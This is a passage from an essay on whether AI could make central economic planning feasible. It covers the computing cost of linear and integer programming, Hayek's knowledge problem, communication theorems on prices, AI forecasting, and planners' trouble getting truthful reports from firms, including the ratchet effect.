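Shalizi also estimated how long Kantorovich's method would take for a country like the Soviet Union. According to the economist Alec Nove, the Soviet Union had 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a linear program with about that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow until it is moved, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables.

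For the fastest methods Shalizi knew, called interior-point methods, mathematicians had proved that the number of steps is at most proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of variables, m the number of limits and ε the acceptable error. If m rises along with n, the work can grow as fast as n^3.5. A thousand times as many variables would then take about 30 billion times as long, and one second would become a thousand years.

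Shalizi considered several ways around the problem and thought none of them would work. Accepting a rougher plan saves little computing, because the work depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. Tolerating an error of one in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand only halves the work. Publishing shadow prices and letting firms decide what to produce doesn't help either, because finding the right prices takes as much computing as finding the plan. The planner also can't divide the economy into independent parts, since they all draw on the same workers. If separate computers planned the parts anyway, each would resemble a firm, and somebody would have to coordinate them.

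His figure of a thousand years depends heavily on the exponent of 3.5, which comes from a guarantee about the worst case. By the same formula, a problem with 12 million variables could take about 6 × 10²⁴ steps. A computer doing a hundred billion steps a second would need nearly two million years for that, yet Shalizi reports that desktop software solved such problems in minutes. In practice, software evidently does far better than the guarantee, partly because each limit usually involves only a few of the variables. The table below starts from his figure of one second for 12 million variables and applies other rates of growth.

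| If the work grows in proportion to | 12 billion variables take about |
|---|---|
| n | 17 minutes |
| n^1.5 | 9 hours |
| n^2 | 12 days |
| n^2.4 | 6 months |
| n^3.5 | 1,000 years |

Shalizi thought nobody could get below the first row. Theorists have since lowered the guaranteed exponent from 3.5 to about 2.4, mainly by finding faster ways to multiply large tables of numbers. An OpenAI model has improved table multiplication again, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the model's results on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. But such methods matter more in theory than in software.

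In practice, the older simplex method, which moves from one corner of the set of possible plans to a better one, is much faster than theorists can explain. In *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts (2026) described new guarantees of its speed that she and her colleagues had proved using assumptions from the manuals of real software. Some newer solvers run on graphics processors and mostly repeat simple multiplications, as in the coal and steel example. This partly answers another of Shalizi's objections, that a supercomputer's many processors would be hard to use on a problem without a special structure.

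A thousand years is therefore a poor estimate of the computing time, but a planner cannot assume nine hours either. Software that quickly solves airline scheduling or oil refinery problems may be slower on a plan in which nearly everything is connected. Samothrakis covered 55,000 goods, about 1/220 of Nove's 12 million, and solved the easier problem of adding up inputs. For plans made up entirely of linear activities, size no longer seems to rule planning out, though nobody has measured how serious the engineering difficulty is.

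### Projects that cannot be split

A plan computed by linear programming can include four fifths of a clinic. Real plans contain many things that are useful only when complete, and activities with a fixed cost. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries. Averaging a plan that includes the flight with one that doesn't gives a plan with half a flight, which isn't workable. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, and Shalizi notes that nobody has an efficient method that works for all of them.

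Suppose the planner has 10 tonnes of steel and three possible projects. A bridge takes 6 tonnes and is worth 12 points. Each of two clinics takes 5 tonnes and is worth 9 points. The best plan is to build both clinics, for a total of 18 points. A planner who started with the project worth the most points per tonne would choose the bridge, which yields 2 points per tonne compared with 1.8 for a clinic. The total would then be only 12, because the remaining 4 tonnes are too little for a clinic.

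No single price for steel would lead builders to choose this plan, because they would give up the bridge only if steel cost at least 2 points a tonne and build the clinics only if it cost at most 1.8. The shadow prices that worked for products A and B therefore fail here, and so would a market with one price for steel.

Integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. The example has only eight combinations of projects to check, but sixty projects would have more than a billion billion. Software can avoid checking most of them by first allowing fractions of projects, which turns the example into an ordinary linear program. The best score is then 19.2, from the bridge and four fifths of a clinic, and no whole-number plan can do better. A planner who has found the plan with two clinics therefore knows that it is at most 1.2 points below the best. Calculating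 similar limits for groups of combinations lets the software discard any group that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

How often this works matters more to a planner than the worst case. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that much better methods for these problems have made hard cases rare, and he thinks people now have to go looking for one. He was writing about computing in general, though, and a national plan that joins millions of fixed costs might turn out to be a hard case. The planner could still settle for a good plan, as long as it had a bound like the 19.2 to show how much better the best plan might be.

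### Planning for an uncertain future

A plan must also include a schedule. In Leontief's basic model, all production happens at once, so the planner has to add dates, stocks and waiting times. Coal in January and coal in June become different goods, which multiplies the number of variables again.

Uncertainty makes the plan even larger. If each month can turn out in three ways, a year can unfold in 3¹² = 531,441 ways. A complete plan would specify how much of every product to make in each case. With 12 million products, that means more than six trillion quantities for December alone.

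Samothrakis avoids this by making a single plan for the year and recalculating it every night from new reports. The nightly corrections keep errors from piling up, and the computer never has to calculate half a million possible years. This works well for decisions that people can change the next day, such as how much bread to bake.

Frequent recalculation works less well for decisions that people must make early. Suppose a mild winter needs 60 units of heating fuel, a cold one needs 100, and the two are equally likely. Fuel stored in summer costs 1 point a unit, fuel bought in a hurry costs 4, and leftovers are worthless. If a planner stores the average of 80 units, it pays 80 points and has an even chance of needing another 20 units, so its expected cost is 120 points. Storing 100 units costs only 100 points, and a planner that stored 80 cannot recover the difference by recalculating every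 night in January.

Mathematicians can include such risks in the calculation, usually by planning for a sample of possible futures. Shalizi grants that this lets a planner work with imperfect figures and do well on average, provided that the errors are random and not biased in one direction. The planner can then no longer claim to have found the best plan, but that seems acceptable, since no investor in a market has found it either.

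### Markets have a hard problem too

Economists often judge an economy by how close it comes to equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. These prices can be harder to find than the planner's prices in the linear program, where a single goal determined the value of steel and labour. Market prices also determine what each person earns and can therefore buy, which changes the prices again.

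Computer scientists have proved that for some ordinary kinds of preferences, such as wanting two slices of bread for every slice of cheese, finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Nobody has a fast general method for solving problems in that class. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a new theorem about PPAD, of a type computer scientists use to show that even approximate answers are hard to find.

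This difficulty applies to idealised markets as well as planners. If traders always reached equilibrium quickly, a computer could find it quickly by simulating them. So either real markets avoid the cases that are hard to compute, or they often fail to reach equilibrium. A planner's failure to reach the textbook equilibrium therefore doesn't show that planning is worse than markets unless markets do reach it.

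Markets can solve an easier problem. Shalizi describes work by Robert Axtell in which people who trade in pairs come close to an equilibrium in a time proportional to n² log(1/ε), much faster than any central method that Shalizi knew of in 2012. But the equilibrium they approach depends on who happened to trade with whom first. Fixed costs also tend to produce monopolies, and the proofs that competitive markets are efficient no longer apply.

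Followers of Hayek can accept all this, since they value markets for discovering and using information, and their argument does not require markets to reach equilibrium. This is a bigger problem for economists who argue that markets are best because they solve the equations.

### What the discoveries of late 2026 change

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The mathematician Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, describes this and several other AI results as major progress. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that linear programming already had polynomial algorithms, but the number of steps they needed could grow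 with the number of digits in the data. If a planner replaced 0.2 tonnes of steel with 0.2000137, the older guarantee allowed more steps. The new algorithm's limit on steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

That settles a famous theoretical question, but it does little to help a planner. Economic figures rarely have more than a few reliable digits, and existing software already handles them. An algorithm can also run in polynomial time and still be slow, for example if its running time grows as n^3.5. The result applies only to linear programs, so it gives no quick way to make all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a bridge or two clinics.

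OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released the same day, implies that a simplex method that moves strictly from corner to corner must sometimes take an enormous number of steps. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the result, because real software does not work so strictly and the smallest example in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

The important result for indivisible projects is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of short conditions, such as "build the dam, or do without the smelter, or import electricity". Any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a planning problem with indivisible projects. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time of at least 2^(cn) in the worst case, where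 n is the number of choices and c is a fixed number above zero.

OpenAI's algorithm does better. As Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, its running time is a polynomial factor multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. If the constant omitted by the O notation were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million choices would be about 970,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every combination. The exponent would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ choices, a number with 78 digits.

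Critics of planning can therefore no longer cite the hypothesis to argue that choosing the best indivisible projects must take exponential time. But planners still have no fast method, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Some researchers have discussed turning the new algorithm into practical software, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it will never beat the standard method.

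### The claim that calculation is undecidable

All these difficulties concern computing time. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, June 2026) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm could solve the economic calculation problem, however long it ran. The paper turns Mises's theory of human action into axioms of formal logic, derives several of his conclusions from them, such as that every choice has an opportunity cost, and uses the proof-checking program Lean to show that the axioms do not contradict one another.

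They sketch the claim about planning, without a proof, in their programme for future research. They ask whether some feasible allocation achieves a target that a policy-maker has chosen. A problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. They say that adding production to their axioms lets them describe an imaginary economy corresponding to each program and input. A method that answered the planning question for every such economy would also solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

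Even a complete proof would have little bearing on planning a particular country. It would rule out a single method that works for every economy the axioms allow, including economies built to imitate a program that runs forever. A real planner has one economy, with limited materials and a plan that ends on a certain date. If the planner chooses among a finite number of projects, a computer could in principle check every combination, though that might take far too long. In the linear program above, adding the two limits proves that the planner can reach 160 points but not 161.

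Komendarczyk and colleagues do not present their claim as replacing the arguments of Mises and Hayek. They say it would not rule out an omniscient planner, because it concerns algorithms on physical devices. It would not favour markets either, because traders also have no general method for answering the question unless they can do something that no computer can.

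## Knowledge that is dispersed, unspoken or out of date

The planner with 100 hours of labour and 60 tonnes of steel could find the best plan because somebody had already supplied the figures. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody can supply them all for a real economy, because the facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the heads of different people. This difficulty is known as the knowledge problem. Hayek wrote that making the best use of resources would be purely a matter of logic if one mind had every relevant fact, and that economists who begin with "given" data assume that this problem has already been solved.

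### Hayek's argument

Hayek accepted planning as such and asked who should do it. A baker who orders next week's flour is planning, and Hayek described competition as planning by many separate people. He thought the choice between central planning and competition depended on whether it is easier to give one authority everybody's knowledge or to give each person the little extra they need to fit their plans in with other people's.

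The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would have to choose the experts. He was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A foreman knows which machine is idle this week. A shipper earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as a better technique, and he argued that they can be used only if the people who know them make the decision or willingly help to make it.

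He also argued that economic problems arise only because things change. A plan that could run for years without amendment would be much easier to draw up, but goods keep arriving because people make new arrangements every day, and one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. A central authority would follow these changes through statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, so a table may show 500 pumps in stock without showing that 40 leak.

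This argument contains several obstacles. There are too many facts for one mind, they are scattered, and they go out of date. People also have tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. In the passage that DBx quoted, Thinking Machines combines three of these obstacles when it describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting". Hayek's 1945 article is mostly about volume, location and change, while the idea of tacit knowledge owes more to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. The distinctions matter because a technology that removes one obstacle may leave another in place.

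### Volume and location

Planners in 1945 needed summaries because clerks had to read everything. A computer can keep a separate record of the position, size and condition of each of 500 pumps. Where such records exist, Hayek's objection to statistics is much weaker, because he objected to them for lumping different things together. Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate, quotes Hayek as saying that the knowledge he meant cannot by its nature enter into statistics, and infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. That doesn't follow from the reason Hayek gave, since a language model can read the separate records.

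Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI turns local knowledge into something a distant office can copy. Text-recognition software makes paper archives searchable. Models learn skills from recordings of people at work, including transcripts and eye movements. Models also find patterns nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud among millions of payments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a head office with good data can now know more about Hayek's examples, half-filled journeys and surplus stock, than somebody on the spot.

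They are probably right about the volume of information. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second. An ordinary office network carries a billion, about 17 million times as many, although carrying information is much easier than understanding it.

Dispersed knowledge is a harder problem, because sensors record only some of what people know. An axle sensor can show that a lorry is half empty, but not that the driver is keeping the space for a customer who usually rings at noon. This knowledge isn't tacit, since the driver could easily explain it if asked. A planner could have an AI system question every driver every morning, which no ministry of the 1940s could have done, but it would still have to guess which questions to ask.

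### Keeping up with change

A planner can keep up with change by measuring more often or by predicting better. Message travel time is rarely a problem on Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention share trading and combat drones, where milliseconds matter. They also mention Mars, where rovers have to act by themselves because a signal from Earth can take about 20 minutes to arrive. In a bakery, the delay comes from noticing and reporting. If a worker hears a mixer's bearing failing at nine in the morning but reports it at the end of the shift, a plan that the computer recalculates every night is wrong for the rest of the day, though the worker could have moved the dough to another mixer at once.

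AI forecasting has improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

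The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also concludes that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few of the best human forecasters are no longer sure they could beat AI.

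A planner could use such forecasts to order grain before a bad harvest or to build hospitals before a population ages. But the contest questions are about public events, such as who will win an election in Nepal, and the people and the bots can read the same news. Professional forecasters are much like the committee of experts whose advantage Hayek conceded. Bots forecast almost as well as these professionals, but that isn't evidence that an AI could predict when a particular mixer will fail if the only sign is a noise that one baker has heard.

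An accurate forecast of total demand can also hide large errors in the forecasts for individual shops. Suppose each of a town's 100 shops sells about 100 loaves a day, give or take 20, and the variations are independent. The town's total of 10,000 then varies by only about 200, or 2 per cent. A planner could predict that total closely and still send too little bread to some shops and too much to others.

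### How prices save communication

People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn it from prices with very little effort. His example was tin. Suppose four groups of firms buy 100 tonnes a month at £20 a kilo.

| Users of tin | Tonnes a month | Stop using tin above |
|---|---|---|
| Toy makers | 20 | £22 a kilo |
| Some can factories | 10 | £25 a kilo |
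| Other can factories | 30 | £40 a kilo |
| Solder makers | 40 | £60 a kilo |

If a mine closes and supply falls to 70 tonnes, the price has to rise until users give up 30 tonnes. At £30 the toy makers and the first can factories stop buying, and the other users take the remaining 70. Now suppose the mine stays open, but a battery maker wants 30 tonnes and will pay up to £100. A price of £30 again balances supply and demand, and the same firms stop using tin without needing to know which event happened.

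When tin has a price, each firm that uses it only needs to watch that price and decide how much to order. Without a price, a planner would have to find out how each firm would cope with a shortage. If 10,000 firms use tin and each describes its needs at 50 levels of scarcity, the planner receives half a million numbers for one metal, and many of them soon go out of date.

Today's price of tin doesn't show how long a shortage will last. A can maker that refits its machines for aluminium will regret it if the mine reopens in a month, yet £30 is the right price today whether the mine reopens or not. Prices for tin to be delivered next year can provide some of the missing information. In this case, a planner who knew why tin was scarce could guide the can maker better than today's price alone. Hayek did not think the adjustments were perfect, but he was impressed that tens of thousands of people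 would use less tin without anyone ordering them to.

Economists later turned his idea into theorems. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, calls a process informationally decentralised if each person or firm starts with information only about itself and so must exchange messages. Economists can then compare processes by how many numbers the messages must contain. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on this work explains that participants may send messages to each other or to a message centre. The theory therefore covers planning boards as well as markets.

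Mount and Reiter in 1974 and Jordan in 1982 formalised Hayek's claim, as Maskin (2015) explains in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*. The main result concerns people who trade fixed stocks of r goods. In a market, each person reports how much of every good they want to buy or sell, and needs to know every price. One number in each list follows from the others, so this takes r − 1 numbers in each direction, or 999 for a thousand goods. No process that always reaches a Pareto efficient allocation can use fewer numbers, and any process other than the market that does so and leaves nobody worse off than at the start needs more.

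The theorem strongly supports Hayek, but only for an economy without production, in which nobody's consumption affects anybody else. Hurwicz adds that where there is pollution, or where the economy has no final date, there may be no finite list of numbers that is sure to be enough. This holds for both markets and planning boards, even if everybody tells the truth.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, extended the theory to goods that can't be divided. They proved that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. Suppose a planner is deciding which of two workshops should get a machine, and learns that it is worth at least 40 to workshop A and at most 60 to workshop B. The planner still can't be sure that A should get it, because it might be worth 45 to A and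 55 to B. To be sure, the planner needs a number, such as 50, that is no higher than A's value and no lower than B's, and that number is a price even if nobody pays it.

Sandbu suggested that an AI planner might do without prices. Nisan and Segal's theorem implies that it can't if it has to learn what things are worth by asking. An AI that already knew all the values wouldn't need to ask, but Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would use numbers like prices to avoid reworking the whole plan after every small change. Nisan and Segal assume that everyone answers honestly. Their proof applies to state workshops as well as private ones, so it supports the claim that a planner needs prices, which is weaker than Mises's claim that it needs private owners.

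The planner may need a price for every combination of machines, because a drill may be useless to a workshop without the matching press. Three machines form 7 combinations, and 30 form more than a billion. Nisan and Segal thought a billion numbers were too many for any human or computer to communicate. Computers can now communicate that many, since a billion numbers take up about 8 gigabytes and fit on a phone, but no manager could work out a billion valuations. A hundred machines would form about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to store.

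Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always reduce the communication needed. Guaranteeing a better result than giving all the machines to the workshop that values the whole set most still takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of machines. Much less is needed when the machines can replace one another, because one price per machine is then enough. Even less is needed when they are identical and the planner accepts an answer close to the best.

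AI could reduce the burden by predicting which combinations matter, so that the planner asks about a few dozen instead of a billion. Nisan and Segal showed that for some patterns of preferences this approach fails even on average. Whether real workshops have such preferences is an empirical question. Without a planner, companies would have to bid for the machines, and they would face the same difficulty.

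### When headquarters should take over

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model combines volume and location. It has a headquarters and N local managers, who each run one branch, such as a café. A branch consists of premises and local knowledge, and the premises are worthless without the knowledge. The parties first agree who owns the premises. Then they all put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings.

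They divide it using the Shapley value, a formula that gives each party the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining. A manager joins before headquarters in half of those orders, so her share depends partly on what she could earn without it. She could earn something alone if she owns the café but nothing if headquarters owns it, so headquarters' ownership gives her less reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

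The result depends on whether her knowledge is alienable, meaning that she can transfer it to someone else. If she can't, local ownership is better, because headquarters would gain nothing from owning premises it couldn't use without her, and she would put in less effort. If AI can record her knowledge, headquarters can own both the premises and the knowledge, and running the cafés jointly brings gains.

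As before, λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could get alone. K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process. Leaving out the terms that are the same under both forms of ownership, the managers' incentives under central ownership add up to

K × λ × (N − 1) / (2(N + 1))

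and under local ownership to

N × [(N − 1) / (2(N + 1)) + α/2]

Central ownership is sure to produce more when the first sum is larger, which is when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process only 10 cafés, λ has to exceed about 15.1 to justify central ownership. The threshold falls to about 3.0 if headquarters can process 50 cafés, and to about 1.5 if it can process all 100. Joint direction that doubled the return on effort would therefore justify central ownership at a capacity of 100, but would fall far short at a capacity of 10.

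The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may also be better at a lower λ, for instance if the work at headquarters matters much more than the managers' work.

The figure of 15.1 also depends on comparing owning every café with owning none. A headquarters that can process ten cafés could buy those ten and leave the other 90 to their managers. By the same arithmetic, λ would need to exceed only about 1.5 for the ten. So limited capacity seems to favour centralising part of a business over centralising none of it.

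AI can also move knowledge outwards from the centre. If a system on a café manager's phone gives her the forecasts and supplier contacts that only headquarters used to have, she can do more alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but they still expect central control to prevail where branches depend heavily on one another. They also warn that people may invest less in their own skills once the centre holds the knowledge. That could make it harder to keep the knowledge up to date. If the school near a café closes and the customers change, somebody has to notice, and the manager has less to gain from noticing under central ownership.

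All this concerns who owns a firm's assets, and a firm can value its assets at market prices. A national planner who wanted to use the formula would first have to work out values for capital goods, which is the calculation problem again.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Whether knowledge is alienable therefore matters a great deal, and tacit knowledge looks like the hardest case. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to state the physics. He also thought that no amount of theory about cars could replace a driver's skill, as Cosmos Institute recalls in its reply to the new advocates of planning. He may have been right about theory, but self-driving cars now drive well because engineers trained them on examples, so machines can evidently acquire some skills that nobody can explain.

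Cosmos Institute answers that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, while business depends on reading people. Its main example is a bank manager whose customer asks for more time to repay a loan. Something about his posture, his way of speaking and his behaviour at earlier meetings makes her uneasy, but she perceives it all at once and could not list the signs. A bank could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record, and might include the conversation and the accounts but leave out the handshake. On this view, the model depends on other people's judgement about what matters, and more computing power would not change that.

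The objection is right about banks' existing files, and the problem may be worse than it suggests. Suppose 100 customers ask for more time to repay. The manager agrees to 80 requests and refuses 20 because she feels uneasy. Of the 80 customers, 76 repay. The bank never learns what the other 20 would have done with more time, so a model trained on the 80 files has almost no data on the cases in which her unease mattered.

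But the bank could test her unease by giving 10 of the 20 more time against her advice. If 5 of them fail to repay, compared with 4 of the 80 she trusted, her unease was a good guide, and recordings of those ten meetings would help to train a model. If all ten repay, she has been turning away good customers. The experiment would cost money, and training would take many more than ten cases, but the result would not depend on anyone's preconceptions about who is trustworthy. The claim that a system can never escape the judgement of whoever chose its data therefore seems too strong.

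Cosmos Institute gives other reasons for trusting her. She can ask an unexpected question and watch the reaction. An AI can do this too if it conducts the meeting instead of only reading the file. She also risks her reputation if she is wrong, though this affects how hard she tries more than what she can know. Finally, she has to weigh the bank's money against a long relationship, with no common measure for the two. A planner faces the same problem, and more facts would not solve it because it is about choosing an objective function.

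Another of its examples is a farmer who knows that the south-east corner of a field drains badly. She could tell somebody in one sentence, and a moisture sensor could find the wet patch without her. A planner lacks this fact because it is one of millions and nobody has asked for it. Advocates of markets weaken their case when they treat all local knowledge as impossible to put into words.

A planner also doesn't have to extract tacit knowledge to benefit from it. It could tell the bank manager how much she may lend and at what interest rate, and let her choose the customers. In the steel example, Lange's board never learned why the boatyards kept ordering steel at 60 hours a tonne. Hayek himself wrote that a central planner would have to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot". Tacit knowledge is a good reason to let people on the spot decide, but a further argument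 is needed to show that they must also own the bank.

### What records of sales leave out

Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, learn from data that a market economy produced. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, argues that these data do not contain what people would have paid or given up in situations that never arose, and that only competitive bidding can reveal it.

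If a café sells coffee to 100 people at £3, its records don't show whether 90 or 20 of them would have paid £4, and more records of sales at £3 wouldn't help. The café could find out by charging £4 for a week, and so could a planner who sets shop prices. For machines and materials, a planner could put questions like those in Nisan and Segal's example to two state workshops. Somebody has to try different prices or ask, but it need not be a competing bidder, so "only" is too strong.

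The preprint also contains data on 127 AI companies from 2022 to 2024. A company's dependence on a model provider and how often it changed direction significantly predicted whether it survived. But all the companies operated in markets, so these results provide little evidence about whether a planner could do without markets. The preprint's other claim, that models cannot supply knowledge that entrepreneurs have yet to create, is about discovery.

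In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that people first perceive, interpret and judge, and that their actions then produce data. Opportunity cost depends on each person's preferences, so she concludes that AI cannot do economic calculation without human input. This is a good argument against a planner that tries to infer everybody's wishes from past data. It is weaker against Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme, in which people keep choosing in shops every day and the planner responds to their choices.

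Acemoglu's more persuasive point is related to this. He reads Hayek as concerned with how people create information and adapt to change, as well as how they use existing facts. A planner with a perfect copy of today's economy could still respond poorly to next year's changes if it had removed the people who would have noticed them.

### When everybody else uses AI

A planner's computer would have to predict people and firms that have computers of their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the danger that machines multiply the contingencies anybody has to consider, so that a planner has to keep improving just to plan as well as before. Ten workshops that can each choose between two methods have 1,024 possible combinations, but if AI lets each of them choose among ten methods, there are ten billion.

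People may also react to the planner's forecasts. Suppose 900 households would normally buy heaters in November, and a planner predicts this and stocks 1,000. The households' AI assistants notice that stocks are low and advise everybody to buy in October, so the heaters run out before the cold weather. The planner needs a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. If it stocked 1,500 heaters and the assistants could see them, nobody would need to hurry and households might buy only 900, but the 600 spare heaters would cost money.

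Cosmos Institute goes further, arguing that a planner has no fixed economy to measure, because an economy depends on what people expect and how they interpret events, and these change whenever somebody observes or intervenes. But a planner can take new measurements when change makes its old model useless. Opening a road changes where people drive, for example, and the town council can then count the cars again and adjust the traffic lights. The planner has to correct its mistakes faster than they accumulate, as does a large firm in a market.

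Markets may also lose some of their advantage. In Project Syndicate, Acemoglu warns that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 grain traders each estimate the harvest with an error of about 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is off by only about 0.3 per cent. If they all use the same model and its estimate is off by about 10 per cent, the average is off by that much too. When everybody relies on one source, the market no longer combines dispersed knowledge in the way Hayek admired.

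The same uniformity might make a planner's work easier. If most firms used a few well-known models, a planner could run copies of them and see how they would respond to a shortage of tin. The planner would still need the instructions and private figures each firm had given its own copy, and firms might prefer to hide these.

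## Getting truthful reports from people and firms

Firms often have good reasons to hide their true figures from a planner. Suppose a pump factory can manage with 50 tonnes of steel, but its manager asks for 60. Even an infinitely fast computer that can read everything people send it will then find the perfect plan for an economy in which the factory needs 60 tonnes. The manager keeps the extra ten as a reserve or swaps them for favours. The computer can't detect the mistake unless the planner has other evidence about the factory.

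Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The planner is the principal, who wants something done. The manager is the agent, who knows things the planner doesn't and has his own interests. These need not be selfish, since he may only want to protect his workers from a target they can't meet. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, complain that computer models of planning such as Cottrell and Cockshott's largely leave out why anybody would comply. They expect AI to make socialism less a problem of calculation and more one of public choice, the branch of economics that studies the incentives of officials and voters.

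### What honest answers cost

Suppose a pump costs 5 to make in a modern factory and 8 in an old one, and the planner can't tell which factories are modern. The planner has to pay 8 a pump to keep the old factories working. A modern factory that poses as an old one then gains 3 on each pump, or 300 on an order of 100, which the staff can take as bonuses or easier work.

The planner can reduce this gain by offering every manager a choice between a contract for 60 pumps at a total price of 480 and one for 100 pumps at 680. An old factory breaks even on the small order and would lose 120 on the large one, so its manager takes the small one. A modern factory gains 180 either way, so its manager has no reason to claim that the factory is old. The planner now pays each modern factory 120 less, but it gets 40 fewer pumps from each old one.

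Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole prove a general version of this trade-off in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983). They assume that money paid to firms costs society extra, for instance because the state raises it through taxes that discourage work. A planner that wants the less productive firms to keep operating must then let the more productive ones keep a surplus. Under the best scheme, the less productive firms also produce less than they would if the planner knew every firm's costs. A faster computer could find the best pair of contracts, but the planner would still have to pay the more productive firms to reveal their costs.

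### Targets that rise after good results

The two contracts work only once. A manager who accepts the order for 100 pumps reveals that his factory is modern, so next year the planner can offer him 500 for the same order instead of 680. If he expects this, he does better to pretend in the first year that his factory is old.

Good results raise next year's target, so managers avoid them. This is called the ratchet effect, and Bhaskar (2014) notes that it was already prominent in discussions of Soviet planning in the 1950s. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a year comfortably and 120 with full effort. The staff earn 10 for every pump above the target and lose 10 for every pump below it, and each pump beyond the hundredth takes effort they value at 4. The first target is 100, and each later target is the previous year's output.

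| | Staff's gain, year 1 | Staff's gain, year 2 | Total gain | Pumps made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort in both years | 120 | −80 | 40 | 240 |
| Full effort only in year 2 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 220 |
| Full effort in both years, target fixed at 100 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 240 |

With the rising target, the staff gain most by holding back in the first year. If the same rule ran for ten years, they would gain most by holding back for nine of them.

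In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) worked out how a firm that knows the rule for revising its targets would weigh higher rewards now against harder targets later. Freixas and colleagues thought it more realistic to assume that planners don't commit to a rule. In their model, the planner may have to offer a more generous first-year bonus than would otherwise be sensible to get the firm to show what it can do.

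A better computer could make the ratchet effect worse, because it would learn a factory's true capacity sooner. It might help if the planner could publish an unchangeable rule for setting targets, but then the planner would have to ignore what it had learned and leave the target at 100 even when hospitals were short of pumps.

The ratchet effect also arises in capitalist firms, as Bhaskar notes, but employers seem able to limit it. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that targets rise after good performance. Yet managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, which suggests that their superiors let them keep part of the benefit. Competition may also help, because a manager who has shown what he can do may get a better offer from another firm. A single national planner has no rival to make such an offer.

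### Firms that expect a rescue

The bonus in the pump example works only if the staff also bear losses. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, calls a firm's budget constraint soft if somebody else, typically the state, will pay when the firm spends more than it earns. The help may be a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan on easy terms. The more strongly the firm expects a rescue, the softer the constraint.

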